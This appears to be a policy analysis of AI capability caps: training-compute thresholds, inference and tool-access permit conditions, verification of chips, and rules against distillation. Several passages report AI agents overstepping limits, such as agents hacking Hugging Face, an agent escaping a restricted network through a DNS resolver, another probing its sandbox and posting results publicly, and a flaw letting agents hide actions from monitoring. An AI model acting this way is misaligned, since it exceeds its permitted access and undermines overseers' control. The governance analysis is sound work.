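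The draft would also allow distillation, as long as somebody has a good base model. By the earlier estimate, DeepSeek's training of a 32-billion-parameter student took at most 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a quarter of the reporting threshold. Without reporting anything, a developer could train a student of that size on about 52 billion tokens, four times as many as DeepSeek's student processed in three passes over its examples. With approval, the limit would be about 520 billion tokens. The draft would therefore prevent long training runs that modify an existing model, but would allow short ones that greatly improve its reasoning.

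Training on the results of extra inference is harder to judge. In reinforcement learning, the attempts are part of the process that optimises the parameters, so they probably count towards the limit. If a developer generates the attempts separately and fine-tunes the model on the successful ones later, the wording is less clear. The answer makes an enormous difference for the earlier example, in which an existing 70-billion-parameter model trains once on 10 billion accepted tokens:

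| Share of attempts accepted | FLOP for updates alone | FLOP including all attempts | Result if attempts count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 5.6 × 10²¹ | No report |
| 1 in 10 | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 1.8 × 10²² | Approval and monitoring |
| 1 in 100 | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10²³ | Ban |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | Ban |

If only the updates count, the developer needn't report any of these projects. A training project that keeps one attempt in a hundred could be either illegal or free of all oversight, depending on what counts. The EU's rule on discarded samples would settle this, and a cap should probably include that rule without the exemption for published data.

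The draft also sets its limits per run. Articles II and IV, which cover definitions and training rules, have no provision for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could train a model on its own best answers, use the improved model to produce better ones and repeat, keeping each round below 10²² FLOP. The inspectors could refuse larger runs that looked like parts of one project, but they wouldn't see the small ones in advance. The EU and California both add later training to the original total, and a cap on old models likewise needs a cumulative allowance to stop developers from avoiding it by splitting training into small runs.

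### Why the draft leaves inference free

Scher and colleagues argue that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous model. If a model could already cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training. A model that automated research might find algorithms efficient enough to make up for limits on hardware. They focus on training because controls on inference would be more invasive. Their draft also provides for monitoring how large groups of chips are used, but mainly to distinguish permitted inference from forbidden training.

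This is a reasonable plan if the cap comes early enough. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on AI progress continuing to need large amounts of training compute, and they see OpenAI's first reasoning models as an early sign that this may be changing. They think the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but that delay could make the technical situation worse. They particularly worry about an innovation that makes much better use of inference or fine-tuning, because it might come with little warning.

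Evidence from 2026 suggests that delay has weakened the plan. AISI found that models released from November 2025 onwards, the month of the draft, could use much larger token budgets than earlier ones. A cap adopted now would exempt these models, and their users could keep increasing the budgets. The draft provides for tests of new models so that the technical body can update the thresholds. It would be sensible to also retest old models with the latest scaffolds.

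### Can inference lift a model past a threshold?

In the first version of his paper, from February 2025, Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold and well below the American ones. With 10,000 times the usual inference compute, it might perform like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, which is above all of these thresholds. His rule of thumb gives nearly the same result. Four orders of magnitude of extra inference replace 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training, so the model would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

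This is practical for a few tasks. If the 70-billion-parameter model usually uses 10,000 tokens to answer, then using 10,000 times as much computation takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per task. About 70,000 such tasks would use as much compute as the original training run. Ord expects the problem to appear first where somebody uses an even larger factor, such as 100,000, on a few important tasks.

He cautioned that many techniques reach a plateau that no amount of extra inference can overcome, so a GPT-4-level model might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase. Getting past the plateau takes a lot of research and engineering. But he thought developers were making rapid progress, since OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

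Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates support the caveat. They expected inference to replace a thousandfold increase in training only where attempts are easy to make and check. The tenfold increase they expected for most language tasks would bring Ord's model up to the EU's threshold, but far short of 10²⁷ FLOP. His example is therefore plausible for tasks such as programming and formal mathematics, but much less plausible for a model's general ability.

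Ord's conclusion became milder. In February he wrote that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach" of using training thresholds. By October he wrote that it complicates the thresholds but that governments need not abandon them. He argues that models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable models will probably still be among those with the most training. The gains from extra inference also plateau, which limits how far a smaller model can catch up.

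A government could try to solve the problem by counting deployment compute towards the threshold. Ord objected to this in the February version because existing thresholds are meant to separate dangerous models from harmless ones, but a combined threshold would depend on how people used each model, so the same weights could be below the limit at one company and above it at another.

He considers a second, lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose post-training prepares them to use a lot of inference compute. He warns that this would make the rules more complicated and less clear. The lower threshold would also cover most leading models, since developers now routinely train them to reason at length. His other suggestion, to assess models with large inference budgets, fits better with the evidence on elicitation.

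### A first filter or a cap

Sara Hooker makes a broader criticism in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). As *Beyond Training* summarises it, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Thresholds also don't account for what people do with a model after training.

*Beyond Training* cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, or using unusually large amounts of inference compute. The EU's guidelines partly address the reuse of models by requiring developers who start from existing weights to count the compute used to train them. Extra inference needs no new training, so no rule for counting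 training compute can capture it.

The usual reply is that a threshold only has to serve as a first filter. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, and a threshold spares the great majority of models from regulation and lets regulators examine the rest more closely. *Beyond Training* accepts thresholds as a first filter but finds them insufficient without rules for what happens after training. The Commission also calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capability. The law allows mistakes to be corrected, since a provider above the EU's threshold can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below it.

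This reply is convincing for a filter, but less so for a cap. A filter still works if extra inference improves all models together, because the models with the most training will usually remain the most capable. A cap is meant to keep models below a dangerous level of capability, and extra inference could push many models under the training limit past that level at the same time. Ord's later argument therefore defends the EU's threshold better than MIRI's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP.

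Scher and colleagues set their limit low partly to leave a buffer for better algorithms, and that buffer would also have to cover the gains from inference. By Ord's rule of thumb, using a thousand times the usual inference compute on a task is equivalent to about 130 times as much training. Where that rule holds, even a hundredfold buffer would be too small.

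## Permit conditions on inference compute and tool access

If no realistic buffer covers the gains from extra inference, a regulator could try to limit the inference itself. A deployment-only permit could set conditions on how people run the model, and five kinds of condition seem possible:

| Condition | What to measure | Who can measure it | Gain it restrains | Useful work it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
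| Computation per task | Tokens, including hidden reasoning | The company serving the model | Longer reasoning, repeated attempts | Long software and research tasks |
| Chips serving the model | Number and speed of chips | Data centres and inspectors | Mass use, large searches, generating training data | Service for some customers, and low prices for the rest |
| Tools and networks | Tool calls and connections | Whoever runs the tools, often the customer | Better scaffolds | Programming agents, web research |
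| Unattended run time | Hours or actions since a person last approved | Whoever runs the agent's loop | Long agent runs | Overnight jobs |
| Access to the strongest settings | Identity and purpose of each user | The company serving the model | All gains, but only for people without approval | Work by people who can't get approval |

### Computation per task

AI companies already count tokens because they charge for them. *Beyond Training* found that the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all report the tokens each request uses and count hidden reasoning separately. A regulator could ask for these figures without waiting for new technology.

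A task is harder to define. A limit on each request would achieve little, because users can divide a long job into many requests, and a hundred attempts at one problem look like a hundred ordinary questions. Companies also limit each account's usage per minute, but they set these quotas to manage demand. In May 2026, Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 30,000 input tokens a minute, or 43 million a day. If most of an agent's tokens are input, even a customer on that tier could match one of AISI's 50-million-token runs in little more than a day. A daily limit per account would be stricter, though some users would open several accounts, and a company with thousands of employees on one account would need an exemption.

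The effect of a limit also depends on the field. In AISI's cyber tests, a limit of 2.5 million tokens would have kept the strongest models' time horizon at about 2 hours instead of 14. Doctors asking medical questions would lose almost nothing, because performance on HealthBench levelled off within the usual budget. Programmers would lose a lot, because agents can check their own work in programming as well as in hacking, so a token limit that restrains hacking would also harm programming.

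A fixed limit would also become less strict over time. With better memory settings, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher using a sixth of the tokens. *Beyond Training* warns that any rule that identifies dangerous use by the amount of computation will weaken as methods improve. The regulator would have to lower the limit whenever re-testing showed that a new scaffold achieved the same results with less compute.

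### The number of chips

A limit on chips restricts how many tasks a model can do, but hardly affects how well it does any one of them. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second in training, according to figures in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A run of 50 million tokens on the 70-billion-parameter model from the first section takes 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about seven minutes at that speed. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train, and long contexts add work, but even at a tenth of the speed they would finish about 20 such runs a day, which is plenty for someone with a single important target.

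The condition would matter more for uses that need millions of tasks, such as generating training data or running thousands of copies of a model to do research. The draft treaty could help limit such uses by allowing its governing council to cap the yearly production of AI chips and its technical body to restrict the speed or memory bandwidth at which chips run.

At present, a regulator would have to inspect data centres or trust the company's own figures. *Beyond Training* found that providers' logs show which region handled a request, but not which chips processed it. None of the providers reports how much energy each request uses, a figure that could serve as an independent check.

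### Tools, networks and OpenAI's two pauses

Whoever runs the scaffold carries out the model's tool requests, and so decides what the model can do. This is often the customer, using its own computers. Of the four providers in *Beyond Training*, only OpenAI offers a ready-made sandbox, an isolated environment in which an agent can run code without touching other systems. The others mostly advise customers on how to build their own. A permit would therefore have to require the holder to impose tool rules on its customers by contract, or forbid tool requests altogether. A ban would make agents much less useful, because a programming agent, for example, couldn't run its code to test it.

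OpenAI has twice applied limits like these to itself. During an internal evaluation in July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused inference in its research clusters for all runs of its frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI reports great cost and delays.

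OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every run with tools, to all tool use by Astra from August. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated systems, which can alert staff. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the inference compute of the runs it monitors, or roughly $2 for a $10 run. Regulators could reasonably require such monitoring as a permit condition for a large company.

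The second pause followed an agent's escape from a restricted network. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's account. On 20 September, an agent in a training run had to find information about a person from biographical clues, using only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned unrelated results, it tried and failed to reach other search engines. It then found that the DNS resolver, which looks up internet addresses, was connected to the public internet. It used this connection to reach an outside chatbot, asked for the capital of France as a test, and then sent 18 more questions.

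OpenAI stopped the run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed other incidents, in which its agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. OpenAI itself gives the DNS incident as the reason.

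OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown software flaws that let them leave sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and described its new defences on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

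The pause is good evidence that a company can stop tool-using inference on its strongest models and restart it within two weeks, but weaker evidence that a regulator could make a company do so. OpenAI seems to have paused only its internal work, so it did not have to cut off paying customers. The technology site tbreak noted that OpenAI's service to customers in the United Arab Emirates kept running through the summer pause too.

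Both pauses were also voluntary. OpenAI decided what counted as tool use and when its repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The two organisations had not verified the fixes. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge, quoted by tbreak, called the summer pause "safety by press release" and questioned whether a company's own promises are enough without government checks. A permit could address part of her criticism by requiring an outside body to confirm the repairs before work resumes.

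### Time without supervision

Long unattended runs give an agent more time to do harm as well as to succeed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI found its agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible, a lot of time and many reasoning tokens. The trade publication IT Brief reports a milder case, in which OpenAI told a long-running model to post its results only in an internal chat. The model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results on the public site GitHub, following the benchmark's instructions. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

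A rule that a person must approve each further half hour might have prevented that. But faster chips fit more steps into the same half hour, so counting the agent's actions would be better. A model working on an Erdős problem for 72 hours would also need more than 140 approvals, and whoever gave them would probably soon stop reading the requests. It makes more sense to require approval for risky actions, such as connecting to a new network, and let an agent work on a proof undisturbed in a sandbox. Some providers already sell software that prompts a person to confirm certain actions.

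A fixed maximum is still useful as a backup. In August, OpenAI described a rule that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. In the September incident, the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, Business Standard reports. A time limit built into the software, if it worked, would not have depended on their decision.

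### Who gets the strongest settings

Companies also restrict who can use certain abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model, in June. OpenAI said on 1 September that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber functions. Neither company needed a regulator to do this, and either could widen access at any time.

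These conditions are probably the easiest to put in a permit, because companies already know a good deal about who their customers are. *Beyond Training* found that all four providers identify accounts, can trace requests and offer different levels of access. But they may not keep the records long enough for an investigation. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to store none of their content. A permit could set a minimum retention period for records of the most powerful settings.

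Restricted access shuts out people who have good reasons to use the restricted functions but no way to get approval, such as a hospital's security staff who want to test their own network. It also does nothing about dangerous behaviour by the model itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and got around the DNS filter were running inside OpenAI, where access was widest, so a permit that covered only customers would not have applied to either incident. Fortune notes that the agents in the July attack lacked the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public models.

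### Telling inference from training

A permit holder also has to show that it isn't secretly training the model. One way to check is to look at the connections between chips. When many chips train a model together, groups of chips work on different text and combine their adjustments to all the weights at every step. For the 70-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per weight, that means exchanging about 140 gigabytes per step.

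Over a link that carries one gigabit a second, each exchange takes about 19 minutes. A training run on 2.4 trillion tokens, with 4 million tokens per step, has 600,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would take 21 years. During inference, copies of the model don't need to exchange anything, and only text goes in and out. The same link could carry a 10,000-token answer in less than a millisecond. Inspectors could therefore allow fast links within the small group of chips that holds one copy and only slow links between groups.

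Slow links prevent large training runs but not small ones. Muennighoff and colleagues' fine-tuning run needed only 16 chips, and a group of that size could have fast internal links. Newer training methods also need less communication between groups. If the groups combined their adjustments only every 500 steps without harming the model, the exchanges would take 16 days instead of 21 years. *Beyond Training* warns that such methods can make the traffic at each site look like ordinary computing. The draft treaty would restrict research into these methods.

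Article VII of the draft therefore combines slow links with other checks. Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic would continuously monitor large groups of chips. Chips could also carry built-in controls that let the treaty's council switch them off remotely. If the technical body couldn't confirm that a facility was following the rules, the facility's AI chips would have to stay off.

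Operators would also have to declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could re-run some of the declared work. With the same weights, prompt and random choices, a model should produce nearly the same text. If 1% of an operator's records were false, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one false record. Re-running records can't reveal undeclared work, so inspectors would also have to compare the declared work with what the chips could have done in that time.

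Re-running a customer's request means handling the customer's text. The draft would limit what inspectors can see and allow different methods at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. Another option is confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip runs the model and signs a statement of which software it used, so an inspector need not read the text. *Beyond Training* found that cloud companies sell the hardware for this, but that none of the four providers offers it with its AI models, and estimates that doing so would take two or three years. Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an answer would reveal even less, but creating them for a large model still takes far too much computation.

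None of these checks would identify the attempts that a model generates for reinforcement learning, because generating them is inference. In the earlier example where one attempt in a hundred was good enough to train on, generation took 97% of the computation. An operator could do all the generation in a data centre with slow links, declare every attempt truthfully and pass every re-run. The weight updates take 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100 chips could complete in about three days. The draft treaty would allow a cluster of that size outside monitored facilities. To detect such a project, inspectors would have to find out what happened to the generated text afterwards, which they can't do by measuring the chips.

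Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much harder to verify that nobody is using an existing AI for dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence, than to verify that nobody is creating a new one. Dangerous and harmless work can run on the same chips at the same speed and differ only in content. In August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to contribute much to such research, but warned that monitoring would become harder and more expensive as models improved, and might become impossible. The models of late 2026 are considerably more capable, so a cap adopted now could rely less on that judgment.

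### Twenty controls and whom they stop

*Beyond Training* (Samar Ansari, University of Chester, September 2026) gives the most systematic account of these controls. The paper lists 20 mechanisms: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already uses the basic technology in a commercial service. Two more could be ready within two or three years, two need five to ten years of research, and one is speculative.

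These ratings are less encouraging than they sound, because a mechanism counts as available if something like it is on the market, even if a regulator could not rely on it. For example, reporting capability test results is one of the 15, but outsiders cannot check that the reports are honest.

The paper therefore also asks whom each mechanism would stop. Its ratings for users and deployers, the organisations that run a model, imply the following numbers of adequate mechanisms out of 20:

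| Resources of the adversary | Against a user | Against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High, such as a state | 3 | 0 |

Companies built most of these controls to manage their customers, so it makes sense that they work best against users. But the holder of a deployment-only permit is a deployer, and the controls are much weaker against deployers (right-hand column). A deployer can switch off its own filters or report false token counts. A state can run the model on its own chips, where no company's controls apply.

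Ansari rates 17 mechanisms inadequate against such a state and three partly effective: confidential computing, signed records of tool use, and rate limits. The rating for rate limits seems generous, because a state that runs its own copy of the model can ignore a company's quotas.

The ratings are mostly one person's judgment. A second person re-rated how ready seven of the mechanisms are, agreeing on five and being one step more cautious on the other two. That is reasonable agreement for a small sample, but the second person did not rate whom the mechanisms would stop. The general pattern is more trustworthy than the individual ratings because it follows from who controls the computers.

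The weak column is less worrying for an ordinary company because, as in other regulated industries, a company that lies to its regulator risks fines, the loss of its permit and disclosures by its own staff. Permit conditions can therefore work in a country with a functioning legal system even where the technology alone would not. An agreement between rival states can't depend on courts in the same way, so Article VII relies on foreign inspectors and physical control of the chips.

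### The dispute over limiting inference

The argument for limits is that without them, extra inference could take existing models past the capability level the cap is meant to prevent. Even Scher and colleagues, who leave inference unrestricted in their draft, accept the need for controls once an existing model is dangerous enough. Limits on use would also give more countries a say. *Beyond Training* points out that much of the world has no frontier training to regulate, so those countries have real influence only at the deployment stage.

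Opponents object that enforcing the limits would invade people's privacy. Training runs are few and belong to companies, but requests to a model can contain medical questions, legal problems and business secrets. *Beyond Training* compares monitoring these requests to the surveillance of communications, and says it is unresolved whether existing privacy laws permit monitoring as detailed as enforcement would require.

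A regulator could reduce the problem by collecting only quantities, such as tokens, running time and the types of tools used, most of which companies already record. But a regulator can't use quantities to distinguish an attack on a power grid from an authorised test of the same one. That requires a person or an automated system to examine the content. Automated monitoring by the company, with human review only after an alert, would expose much less than giving a regulator access to every request, but it would still be surveillance, and people would have to trust the company with it.

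Another objection is that permit conditions would burden ordinary users, few of whom pose a danger. A high limit would largely avoid this for most people. If the limit were 10 million tokens per job, a 10,000-token answer would use a thousandth of it. Software companies and scientists would regularly exceed the limit, so they would need quick approval. If approval took weeks, the permit requirement would hold back much of the work that makes these models valuable.

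Open weights are the most serious difficulty, because someone who runs a downloaded model has no provider to count tokens or restrict tools, and can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. Networks that divide a model among many small computers could spread the work across several countries. *Beyond Training* concludes that only controls on chips could reach such uses. Even the strict version of the draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. By the cautious estimate above, a 16-chip cluster could complete about 20 long runs a day on the 70-billion-parameter model.

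Supporters can reply that the rules don't need to cover every model to be useful. Astra runs on servers that OpenAI and its cloud partners control, so conditions on those servers would cover its use unless someone stole the weights. That gains time, but how much depends on how quickly open models catch up, which distillation speeds up.

The objections apply most strongly to a low token limit, which would do the most damage to legitimate work and need constant revision. Sandboxes, monitoring of tool use and approval for the strongest cyber functions target dangerous uses more precisely, and companies already have versions of all three. A regulator could reasonably require all three for the most capable hosted models, including those a company runs internally, along with outside checks that these measures work. But a company cannot enforce any of these conditions once it has published a model's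 weights, so a permit to publish would have to depend on what the model could do without them.

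## Permit conditions on training on model outputs

Distillation helps other models catch up sooner, so conditions on a hosted model gain less time. Just Security, a forum on law and national security, cites testimony by Chris Meserole that distillation has helped cut the lead of US models over foreign ones from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of companies that sell closed models, so he has an interest in that explanation. But AISI also found that the gap between closed and open models in cyber skills shrank from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026.

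A regulator could require a licence to train a new model on a capped model's outputs. The rule would have to define which outputs and which training it covers, provide a way to detect breaches, and make either the capped model's operator or the new model's developer responsible for them.

### Which outputs and which training

A student model can learn from a teacher model's answers, its reasoning, and its judgments about which answers are better, according to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. If the teacher only grades the student's own attempts, the student may never train on text the teacher wrote, so a rule about copied text would miss this. A rule against any use of a model's output to improve another model would be too broad, because it would also cover a developer who asks Claude to fix a bug in training software.

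The most detailed legal definition so far is in a U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283, 2026). It defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The definition applies only if the person querying the model also gets around access controls, uses false or unauthorised credentials, or breaks terms that specifically forbid such training. Investigators may infer the purpose from the volume and timing of the queries, their concentration on particular skills, or coordination between accounts. Training that the model's owner permits is exempt.

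That exemption makes sense in a law against theft, but it would defeat a rule meant to support a training cap. The operator of a capped model has the best access to its outputs, including their exact probabilities, and AI companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. Under a cap, the regulator would have to give permission instead of the owner.

Four kinds of rule seem possible:

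| Rule | Who is responsible | How a breach comes to light | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in the terms of use | The customer | The operator investigates | Third parties, and the operator itself |
| Duty to detect bulk extraction | The teacher's operator | Patterns across accounts | Small collections of data |
| Duty to declare data sources | The student's developer | Audits and the operator's logs | Text of unknown origin |
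| Counting the teacher's compute | The student's developer | The same declarations | No obvious share to count |

### A ban in the terms of use

Major AI companies already forbid customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models. A company can sue a customer who does so, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it, as *Learning or Extraction?* (Tiwari, 2026) explains. A developer who buys the outputs from a data broker may not have broken any contract.

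Other American laws don't reliably fill this gap. Copyright requires a human author, so a model's answers have no protection. Trade secret law is also a poor fit because the company gives the model's answers to anyone who pays. Tiwari thinks a trade secret claim might still succeed, based on a case in which 43 million insurance quotes were scraped from a company's public website. The court accepted that anyone could look up a quote, but found that using a bot to collect so many could be improper. It is unclear whether courts would apply this reasoning to a customer who stays within the provider's limits.

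A permit could require the holder to include the ban in every contract and to make resellers do the same. The holder would still decide whom to enforce it against, and might sue a competitor while ignoring violations by a valuable customer.

### The 2026 disputes

A duty to detect extraction would put the work on the teacher's operator. The best evidence on whether this is feasible comes from the companies' own investigations. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese developers of running campaigns through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

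| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, programming, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming agents, tool use |

That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. A per-account limit would therefore have caught little. Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts, such as repetitive prompts about the same narrow skills, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. It attributed the campaigns to the three companies with high confidence, using IP addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies.

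None of the three labs had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. But Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model was a product of distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

On 30 September, OpenAI described a July campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, in which over 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious requests. OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence. Tom's Hardware adds that OpenAI didn't disclose the campaign's success rate or how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

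The NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations the same month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name six developers, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had accused, and claim that distillation is central to these companies' strategy. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. They may mean later DeepSeek models. Regulators who impose penalties would need evidence that an accused company can examine and answer.

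These cases suggest a large operator can find large campaigns but has trouble ending them. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Small collections are harder to find. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 solutions from a teacher model, which would hardly show up in a popular service's traffic.

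Permit holders should therefore be required to monitor for extraction, report it and close the accounts involved promptly. Penalizing them for every successful extraction would give them a reason to look less carefully.

A distillation campaign spread over several companies can look small to each of them. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information on distillation in early 2026. But competitors who agree on which customers to exclude could break antitrust law. A bill introduced in July would protect such cooperation when it concerns serious security risks. According to the summary in the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies would have to notify the Department of Justice before any coordinated action, and price-fixing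 and boycotts would remain illegal.

### Hiding, altering and marking the outputs

Operators can also make their outputs less useful for training other models. OpenAI shows users summaries of its models' reasoning but hides the full text. To test the effect, it trained some copies of a student model on what users normally see and others on the teacher model's exact reasoning. Asianet Newsable reports that the students trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests, and kept an advantage after further reinforcement learning when they had large inference budgets. The comparison measures only what the hidden reasoning adds, and a student can still learn from the visible answers.

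OpenAI has also made the hidden text harder to extract. In its own tests with automated attackers, the average success rate for extracting reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. If the rates for earlier requests applied to each of the 16,000 requests in the July campaign, the attackers would have obtained about 8,600 pieces of reasoning from the older model, more than enough for an experiment like that of Muennighoff and colleagues. They would have obtained only 32 from the newer model, which is far too few. Attackers could still find a method that OpenAI didn't test.

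This protection gives customers less insight into what their agents are doing. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that the reasoning often shows the first sign of an agent going wrong, so hiding it lets a bad run continue longer. He also reports that OpenAI's service now drops the later reasoning if a user edits an earlier message. This could hurt scaffolds that rewrite their own history. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse when the harness discarded its reasoning after every move.

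Another defence is to give suspected distillers slightly worse answers, which NSA, CISA and FBI recommend. Anthropic is developing safeguards that make outputs less useful for distillation without degrading the service for legitimate customers, but has reported no results. The operator may suspect the wrong people. Suppose 100 of a million accounts belong to distillers, and a detector flags 99% of these and 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 99 distillers and about 1,000 innocent customers, so over 90% of the altered answers could go to innocent customers. Customers can appeal if their account is closed, but they may never notice a slightly worse answer about a medicine or a bridge.

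Watermarks leave the meaning of the text mostly intact. In a common design, software uses a secret key to divide the possible tokens into two halves at each position, and makes the model slightly more likely to pick from the favoured half. Anyone with the key can count how many of a text's n tokens, g, come from the favoured halves. Without a watermark, about half should, and the excess in standard deviations is:

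z = (g − n/2) / (√n / 2)

If the watermark raises the favoured share to 60%, z reaches 4 after 400 tokens. Unmarked text would score that high by chance about once in 30,000 tests. A student trained on marked text may pick up a faint version of the same preference. If its favoured share is 51%, an inspector needs about 40,000 tokens to reach the same confidence, which is feasible to collect with access to the student.

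The watermark works less well in arithmetic and code, where often only one token is right. Rewriting the text also weakens the watermark. Even a clear positive result shows only that the student trained on watermarked text, which its developer may have found on a public website.

### Declaring the data and counting the teacher

A duty to declare sources would make the student's developer responsible for recording, for each set of model-written data, which model wrote it, when, how many tokens it contained and what the student learned from it. Inspectors could compare this record with the teacher's logs and look for a watermark. A false declaration would itself be an offence, and would be easier to prove than the theft of a capability. Inspectors would need access to the developer, and logs would have to be kept for longer than 30 days, OpenAI's default for some of its records.

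With such declarations, a regulator could also count some of the teacher's training compute towards the student's cap. Suppose a student's own training takes 10²¹ FLOP and its teacher's took 10²⁵. The teacher uses 100 billion parameters per token and writes 10 billion tokens for the student, which takes 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Over its working life the teacher writes 10 trillion tokens in all, so the student gets 0.1% of them. The last column applies the limits for new models in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues:

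| What the rule counts | Student's total (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 10²¹ | No report |
| The above, plus writing the data | 3 × 10²¹ | No report |
| The above, plus 0.1% of the teacher's training, in proportion to tokens | 1.3 × 10²² | Approval and monitoring |
| Training and data, plus a fixed 1% of the teacher's training | 1.03 × 10²³ | Approval and monitoring |
| Training and data, plus all of the teacher's training | Just above 10²⁵ | Ban |

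The same student can therefore be illegal under one rule and need no report under another. There is a reasonable argument for counting some of the teacher's compute, because the student gets abilities that its own 10²¹ FLOP could not have produced. But the student doesn't get all of the teacher's abilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the developer obtains and how much compute is available to train it.

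Counting all of the teacher's training toward a student's total ignores these differences, because training on one answer would add as much to the total as training on a billion. A thousand students of the same teacher would together report 10²⁸ FLOP, although the teacher was trained only once. The rule would also ban a weak student while letting its stronger teacher keep running. That could make sense if the developer planned to publish the student's weights, since nobody could withdraw them later. It makes much less sense for a smaller version of the teacher that the same company runs under the same permit.

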